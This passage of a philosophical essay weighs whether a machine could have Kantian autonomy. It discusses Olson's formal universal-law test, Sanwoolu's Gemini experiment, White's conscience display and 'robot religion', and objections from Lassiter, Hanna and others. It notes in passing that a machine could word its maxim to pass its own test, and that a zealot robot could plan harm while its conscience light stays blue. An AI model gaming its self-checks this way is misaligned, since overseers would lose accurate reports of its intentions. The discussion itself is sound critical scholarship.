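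Powers considers three versions of the procedure. In the *mere consistency* version, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. In the *commonsense reasoning* version, it can withdraw a conclusion when it learns of an exception, just as we assume a bird can fly until we hear it is a penguin. In the *coherence* version, it asks how a new maxim fits with what it already accepts, as people do when they revise their beliefs.

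Suppose a machine applies the simplest version of the test to the lying promise. It stores the maxim as "When I need money, I will make a false promise to repay it", replaces "I" with "everyone", and looks for a contradiction. It finds none, because the sentence describing a world where everyone in need makes false promises is consistent, even though that world would be unpleasant. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, had already warned that such a test may be vacuous and forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. He suggested adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

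*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) shows what other information the machine needs. Olson turns the universal law formula into a formal logic and tests it on Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to Jan. Olson supplies the first three steps as background facts.

1. Somebody other than Karli also wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay gets the money only if the lender believes it.
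3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
4. If everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise, at least one other person does.
5. So no lender believes any promise to repay.
6. So Karli's false promise will not get her the money.
7. But in acting on her maxim, Karli assumes that her false promise will get her the money.
8. So she wills a contradiction, and her maxim is impermissible.

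The background facts don't include a rule that lying is wrong, so the machine worked this out itself. But step 3 is too strong. If it were true, a single liar anywhere would destroy the practice of promising, and Karli's lie would fail in the real world too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional defeats, and wants to extend the logic to handle ideas like "few" and "most".

The result also depends on how Karli describes her action. Suppose the machine stores her maxim as "When I need money, I will sign a loan agreement." This description may be true, and lending could carry on as usual if everyone did the same. The maxim passes because it leaves out the lie. Olson admits that even a murder might pass if the maxim described it as destroying "a collection of cells".

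A maxim can also be too detailed, such as one of lying only to people called Jan on the first Tuesday in June. Olson deals with this by replacing particular people with variables and leaving circumstances out of the maxim, so that nobody can tailor it to get the verdict they want. But some circumstances are morally important. Sanwoolu (2025) discusses somebody who promised Toby $5,000 under duress. Olson's machine could treat this differently from an ordinary promise only if an engineer had defined coerced promises as a separate kind of act. The judgment that coercion matters would then come from the engineer rather than from the test.

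Olson's treatment of murder has a further problem. Karli plans to kill Jan, who is competing with her for a job. The logic forbids this because, if everybody did the same, somebody would murder Karli and she would not keep the job. The verdict is right, but surely the main thing wrong with the murder is what it does to Jan.

The humanity formula deals with this directly, but applying it takes ethical insight. Karli has to recognise Jan as a person with ends of her own and see whether Jan could agree to what Karli is doing. Olson reports that Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 formalisation of the humanity formula relied on an informal and subjective notion of affect. Sanwoolu argues that the universal law formula is enough, because Kant thought of the formulas as one and the same, so they should give the same results. That may be true for people who already describe their maxims properly. Somebody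 who saw Jan as an end in herself would not describe killing her as destroying cells, but a machine with only the universal law test might.

### Kantian machines without moral agency

Sanwoolu agrees with White that encoding Kant's duties in a machine does not make it autonomous. The machine would follow them because its makers built it to, and even Powers's machines are only explicit ethical agents in Moor's scheme. But Sanwoolu thinks a machine can be aligned with Kant's principles without being a moral agent. A child whose parents forbid lying may tell the truth without understanding why, and it is still good that the child does so. Similarly, we can require machines to follow moral constraints without holding them morally accountable.

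Sanwoolu also proposes a solution to the problem of describing maxims. Human beings use practical judgment to decide which features of a situation matter. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, weigh the words in a passage against one another, so they can distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". Sanwoolu considers this ability a functional equivalent of judgment.

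To illustrate this, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini in 2024 to apply the categorical imperative to Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave his maxim as using the oven even though it wastes energy, and this maxim failed the test. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, the verdict changed with the wording. Using the oven because he could not afford a better one "might pass or fail". Using it just this once, while working towards a more sustainable solution, was more likely to pass.

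Sanwoolu takes these answers as evidence of sensitivity to context, and Harry's poverty is relevant. But Harry does the same thing in every case, and the verdict depends on which maxim we attribute to him. Sanwoolu hadn't told Gemini why Harry used the oven, so no model, however capable, could have known. A machine that tested its own conduct in this way would have to report its maxim honestly; otherwise it could choose a wording that passed. Sanwoolu also notes that Gemini argued from consequences, such as the depletion of resources, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in Harry's will.

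Sanwoolu suggests training an AI system by letting it observe how a Kantian agent behaves and infer the values behind the behaviour. But Kant thought that experience can never establish with certainty that anybody has acted from duty, so we could not be sure that we had chosen the right person for the system to imitate. This would trouble White more than Sanwoolu, who wants the machine to behave well but does not require it to have a moral motive.

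Another Kantian proposal asks only that AI conform to legal law. For Kant, law concerns outward conduct, so it requires the borrower to repay his loan but doesn't require him to do so from duty. A machine that cannot act morally can still conform to laws that protect people's freedom and rights. *Rightful Machines* similarly uses a standard of justice, not ethics, to resolve conflicts of obligation such as the trolley problem, where saving several people from a runaway trolley means diverting it towards one. It then proposes a form of logic programming that can handle such conflicts.

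This is the best defence of rule-bound machines against White, because it gives a Kantian reason to require only what they can do. White could reply that this is no longer machine ethics, and defenders of these machines could agree. They would have more trouble with unjust laws, because a machine that only conforms to law would follow those too, just as the till follows its program.

### Models that nobody programmed by hand

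White was criticising machines whose rules an engineer writes out. Developers now train language models on large numbers of examples instead of writing a rule for everything a model does. *Taking Principles Seriously* contrasts trained systems, such as one that learns from lay people's perceptions of fairness, with systems that use principles such as the categorical imperative, written in symbolic logic. White does not discuss today's trained models, so applying his critique to them goes beyond what he wrote.

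White's complaint that rules can't cover every situation applies much less to a trained model, which can respond sensibly to a burning house without a rule about cats. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI similarly asks them to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. But the models still follow instructions from developers and users, within limits that OpenAI sets. A model that uses this kind of judgment is still some way from Kantian autonomy. It is more like Arkin's soldier, who may have to work out how to carry out a mission that his commander has defined.

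The complaint about the till is harder to escape. Sanwoolu thinks that trained models are still heteronomous because their decisions come from encoded rules and patterns in data. This cannot be the whole reason, since parents and teachers also shape a child from outside, yet she may grow up to keep her promises because she sees that she could not will a lying promise as a law. Kant would ask why she keeps them now, not who taught her to. A model that keeps its promises only because its training rewarded it is like the shopkeeper who is honest because honesty is good for business.

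## What would Kantian autonomy require of a machine, and could a machine have it?

White thinks a machine could do better than the prudent shopkeeper. His 2014 draft describes what the machine would need, though the Kant paper may put this differently.

1. The machine regards itself as the author of its principles, independently of "foreign influences" such as desires or outside commands.
2. It sees itself both as a body with needs and as a member of the kingdom of ends.
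3. It feels a pull between its needs and its duty.
4. Its conscience measures how far its situation, or one it is thinking of bringing about, falls short of the ideal.

Suppose Bruno's nursing machine is almost out of power when a patient rings. Its body needs the charger, but it could not will that all nurses put their own comfort before a patient's call, so it ought to go to the patient first. For White, moral agency appears in this movement from need to duty, so the machine must have needs and be able to act against them. If it goes to the charger instead, its conscience registers an error, which it measures against the kingdom of ends rather than the hospital's targets.

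A machine that "regards itself" as the author of its principles would have to deliberate as an author does, and give up any principle it found it could not will as a law. Saying that it wrote its principles would not be enough, since a tape recorder could play the same words.

White also takes from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) three ideas that he thinks an autonomous agent must have: that it is free, that it is immortal, and that there is a supreme good, which Kant identifies with God. He interprets them loosely. For him, thinking of oneself as immortal means thinking as if the body set no limits on the laws one can make, and belief in a particular God isn't necessary. But for Kant, only freedom is a condition of the moral law. In his view, we have to assume immortality and God if virtue is ever to be complete and happiness is to match it. A machine could therefore be autonomous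 without being religious, although White later proposes giving robots a religion.

### Cells, feelings and maxims

To show that engineers could build such an agent, White borrows three ideas from biology and cognitive science.

*Autopoiesis* means self-production. A living cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs. In contrast, a factory ordinarily makes a robot's parts, and somebody else gives the robot its function. A cell also depends on its *niche*, the surroundings that it helps to shape. The cell can survive some disturbances but not others. White treats the kingdom of ends as a niche on the largest scale, because rational agents make a world that either supports or undermines further rational action. He says that broken promises, like pointy sticks, can burst a membrane.

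*Homeostasis* is the balancing of forces inside and outside a body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that bodies tend towards "fluid" states and away from "strained" ones, and that our feelings reflect how easily life is going. White thinks this explains Wallach's composite feeling. He also uses it to explain how the moral pull works, since a conscientious agent would feel strain at an end that conflicted with the ideal.

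*Decoupling* means acting on internal models instead of reacting directly to one's surroundings. White starts with the micelle, a tiny bubble of molecules whose surface shields its interior, and works up to people who use symbols to compare possible worlds. The borrower who imagines everyone making false promises briefly decouples himself from his need for cash. Of the three ideas, this is the most useful to a Kantian because the universal law test requires an agent to think about a world it is not in.

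The other two prove less. White applies the same logic to molecules, which settle towards low-energy arrangements, and says it can describe any material system. If so, we cannot use it to identify which systems are autonomous. Self-maintenance is also a poor foundation for duty, since a tapeworm maintains itself at its host's expense. White replies in effect that an agent's niche includes everyone else, so a liar damages surroundings he needs. But this gives the borrower only a prudential reason to be honest, as fear of the courts would.

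### Do robots have the wrong material?

According to White, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke distinguishes "phenomenal" autonomy, which observers ascribe to a machine, from "noumenal" or true autonomy, which arises only in systems that organise and produce themselves. Ziemke concludes that robots are not autonomous, however independent they look, because they lack the material to do this.

White argues that Kant's distinction between organisms and machines is a test of life, not autonomy. In a passage White quotes from the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant says that the parts of an organism produce one another, whereas a machine has only "moving power". But autonomy belongs to all rational beings, and Kant uses "noumenal" to refer to a being considered apart from time and bodily need, so autonomy can hardly depend on chemistry. An autonomous agent does need some tension between its material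 projects and its duty, but a machine's need to recharge can create that tension as well as hunger can.

This is a good answer to Ziemke as an interpretation of Kant, but it makes most of the biology optional. Either a Kantian machine must produce itself, and engineers have to build one that does, or autopoiesis is only an analogy. White says there is room for an agent that is not living "in some organic sense", which suggests he intends the analogy.

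Even the material obstacle may be temporary, because a robot doesn't have to be made of metal. Benossi and Bernecker mention xenobots, which scientists assembled from living frog cells. Xenobots can move towards a target and heal after being cut, although healing is still far from making laws.

### A conscience with a display

White suggests that people could read a machine's conscience directly. The machine would compare each end it was considering with "established ideal primitives". Its conscience would forbid any end that didn't fit them, and the machine could go on planning for one that did. A light would turn from blue towards red as the intended action departed from the ideal, and a number on the machine's chest would score its past actions. A machine working to improve the world might be allowed to cover its panel.

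Suppose Bruno's machine thinks of telling a frightened patient that the surgeon is coming, although nobody has called the surgeon. The light turns red and the ward sister can step in before the machine speaks, whereas she gets no such warning when a human nurse thinks of telling the same lie.

But the light shows only how far the machine departs from its own ideal. White imagines a "robot zealot" with an especially strong inclination towards some ideal state of affairs. If that ideal excluded foreigners, the light could stay blue while the zealot planned to get rid of them. Somebody would have to check the ideal separately. And if an engineer had installed the ideal and the machine could not question it, the conscience would be hard to tell from the moral governor that White rejects.

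The wording of maxims is also a problem here. "I will comfort the patient" might show blue and "I will deceive the patient" red, even though both describe the same sentence said to the same patient.

### Could it be perfectly reliable?

White gives conflicting answers about how reliably a Kantian machine would act morally. Early in the draft he concedes to Tonkens that such a machine could act immorally, and to Versenyi that it could not be perfectly safe. Later he says that its reliability will depend on how thoroughly we corrupt it. By the end he calls such machines "perfectly reliable". He reasons that wrongdoing takes malice, negligence or a lack of feeling, and that an agent in harmony with the kingdom of ends has none of these and is reluctant to leave that state.

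White claims only that the machine would *attempt* nothing but right actions. This is less than what a hospital means by reliability, since a nurse with a perfectly good will can still misread a label.

If a machine's will were perfectly reliable because it could not fail, it would be what Kant calls a *holy will*, which agrees with the moral law by its very nature. Manna and Nath (2021) quote Kant on this idea in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. No imperative applies to a holy will, because it makes no sense to tell it what it ought to do. A machine with such a will would not act from duty, so it would not be the kind of agent that White and Tonkens are arguing about.

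A machine that could not do wrong could still be free. Kant denied that we can define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law, so Tonkens is wrong if he thinks that whatever cannot do wrong has no freedom. Bojanowski argues similarly in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?* that a morally perfect being would still recognise the law as a norm but would not experience it as an obligation.

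White can't make use of this, however, because a holy will has no bodily needs, while his machine has a body that needs power and feels drawn to its charger. A person may feel temptation all her life and never give in, and a machine might do the same, but that wouldn't guarantee that it never will. White's own description supports only the weaker claim that a machine might never give in, since he says that an agent in harmony with the ideal "cannot easily" move away from it, and that torture can break a man from his God.

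Hooker and Kim reach a stronger conclusion with a shorter argument. They argue that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, and we can protect ourselves from smart machines by making sure they are truly autonomous. An autonomous action must be ethical, but the lying borrower is able to give himself the moral law and on this occasion does not. If this ability makes him autonomous, then autonomous agents can be unethical. If he is autonomous only when he uses it, then a machine that is truly autonomous now might not be later.

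Versenyi thought the only way to make robots safe for people was to make them "morally isomorphic" with us, identical to human beings in structure and programming. White narrows this to the morally relevant structure, that of an agent that governs itself and has a stake in the future. Human beings are not safe, though, and a machine with our moral structure could lie as Kant's borrower does. We would at least understand such a machine, because we have long practice in educating, persuading and restraining one another. But that practice depends on human bodies as well as human minds. Children are weak while they are learning to behave, and nobody can copy a badly brought-up child thousands of times, as they could a machine's program.

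### Can White answer those who say it is impossible?

In his reply to White in *AI & Society*, Charles Lassiter finds White strongly committed to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. The draft supports this reading, since White calls the mode of embodiment "beside the point" there and says that only the capacity to be in harmony with the ideal matters, whatever it feels like. Lassiter may be answering either of White's papers, because he calls the one he read "Autonomous Reboot" and both titles begin that way.

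Lassiter resists functionalism by appealing to *4E cognition*, an approach that treats minds as embodied, embedded in their surroundings, enacted through what we do, and extended into our tools. This is awkward for White because Francisco Varela, one of his main authorities on autopoiesis, helped found it. But functionalism is a respectable position, and showing that White holds it does not show that he is wrong.

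Lassiter's alternative begins from what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, a machine is autonomous when members of the moral community adopt these attitudes in response to its actions. So if Bruno's machine ignores the bell, it matters whether the ward sister resents this or reports a fault. White's example of the colonial powers is a good reply, since the peoples they misjudged were still autonomous. Lassiter could say that autonomy depends on the attitudes people *ought* to have, but then he would need to explain what makes an attitude fitting, which White's account of the agent tries to do.

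Manna and Nath argue that present AI systems follow hypothetical imperatives, which programmers choose in order to please users, and so at best conform to duty as Kant's shopkeeper does. White can accept this because he is describing a different kind of machine. They also argue that Kantian freedom does not fit any deterministic model of agency, which is harder for him to answer. White compares the moral tension in his machine to that of a spring, but Kant ridiculed the idea that a being is free merely because the causes of its behaviour lie inside it. He compared such freedom to that of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once wound up.

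He could reply that human brains are part of nature too, yet Kant did not conclude that people are unfree. Kant thought we could regard the same action both as an effect of natural causes and as a free choice. If having neurons does not rule this out, it is hard to see why having circuits would. But this argument shows only that a machine might be free.

Benossi and Bernecker also want evidence that a robot has access to the moral law and an autonomous practical reason. Their abstract says that robots could not possibly meet this standard, while their introduction says only that it is very unlikely they ever will. White could accept the second claim. Benossi and Bernecker also reject the popular objection that robots cannot be moral agents without emotions, arguing that responsibility depends on deliberation, not instinct. This doesn't help White much, since his agent needs something like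 instinct to conflict with its duty.

For Bojanowski, access to the law involves being conscious of violating it when we do wrong, and finding this humiliating. A deep-learning system responds to statistical patterns and, like Pavlov's dog, learns to do what *we* think is right. He calls this ersatz morality "shmoral". He excludes artificial general intelligence from this argument, so it does not rule out White's machine, whose conscience is meant to provide the missing awareness. But a thermostat also measures the gap between a room's temperature and an ideal one. White has to explain why his machine would be conscious of doing wrong when a thermostat is not conscious of the cold, and he has set aside the question of what the machine's condition feels like.

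Robert Hanna, in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, gives ten reasons why no digital computer could be conscious, be intelligent and equal Kant's achievements. He says, for example, that a computer cannot exceed the limits that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems set for formal systems, and that it cannot pretend to be a computer because it already is one. Nobody has shown that Kant had all the abilities Hanna credits him with, and a night nurse doesn't need them all. Most of the ten reasons therefore don't count against White's machine.

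Hanna's first reason does apply to White's machine. He thinks consciousness is the form of a whole living animal, and that looking for it in the brain alone is like looking for a university in its administration building. On this view, no machine could be conscious. This is a stronger form of Ziemke's objection, and White can't answer it by describing what his machine does, because Hanna denies that doing the right things is enough. But Hanna's argument is also incomplete. He points out that we already know how to produce consciousness, by having children, but this doesn't show that there is no other way.

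### From conscience to robot religion

The draft leaves it unclear where a machine would get its ideal. White (2022), in *On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self Development in Natural and Artificial Systems*, suggests that it could grow up with one. He is answering Mateusz Woźniak, who doubts that there is a constant "I" beyond the "me" that changes with its surroundings. White identifies the "I" with a lifelong project, which the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset called a vocation. White thinks people form this project in adolescence. It may aim at a condition they never expect to see, such as the kingdom of ends. We notice the project most when somebody breaks with routine, as a conscientious objector does.

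White proposes to model this in neural networks that work on several timescales, with moral principles in the slow upper layers and passing circumstances in the fast lower ones. He regards prayer as a way of reinforcing one's highest goals and sees nothing to prevent a robot from doing something similar. An ideal that develops in this way is more plausibly the machine's own than one an engineer types in. But adolescents form bad projects as well as good ones, and White says how the project is shaped determines what the agent values from then on.

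In *Variable Value Alignment by Design*, White applies the idea to value alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values. He returns to robots that are isomorphic with human beings and would acquire values as we do, but human beings value different things. White contrasts Saint Augustine, who judged himself against timeless ideals, with cognitive scientists such as Georg Northoff, who in White's view treat a failure to adapt to social norms as a disorder. Augustine lived while Rome was collapsing, and a robot that adapted perfectly to a society like that would share its faults.

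White therefore suggests training robots on unchanging ethical principles alongside everyday tasks, then taking them offline to ruminate on cooperative and nonviolent ways to improve an unjust world. He calls this "robot religion". Engineers could check a robot's values by stimulating the simulated nerve connections that hold them, a more sophisticated version of the coloured light. He hypothesises that in people, the projections of spindle neurons fix these values more or less for life.

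In a robot, this would stop a corrupt society from talking it out of good principles, but it would also stop a wise society from correcting bad ones. White says the designer can choose between Augustine's orientation and the conventional one, and he compares religious institutions to a pacemaker that keeps personalities steady from outside. In Kant's terms, both orientations are heteronomous. He held that even a will that obeys God only because God commands it does not give itself the law. To be autonomous, White's robot would have to be able to examine its religion and reject any principle it could not will as a law. Its designer could not then be sure which values it would end up with.
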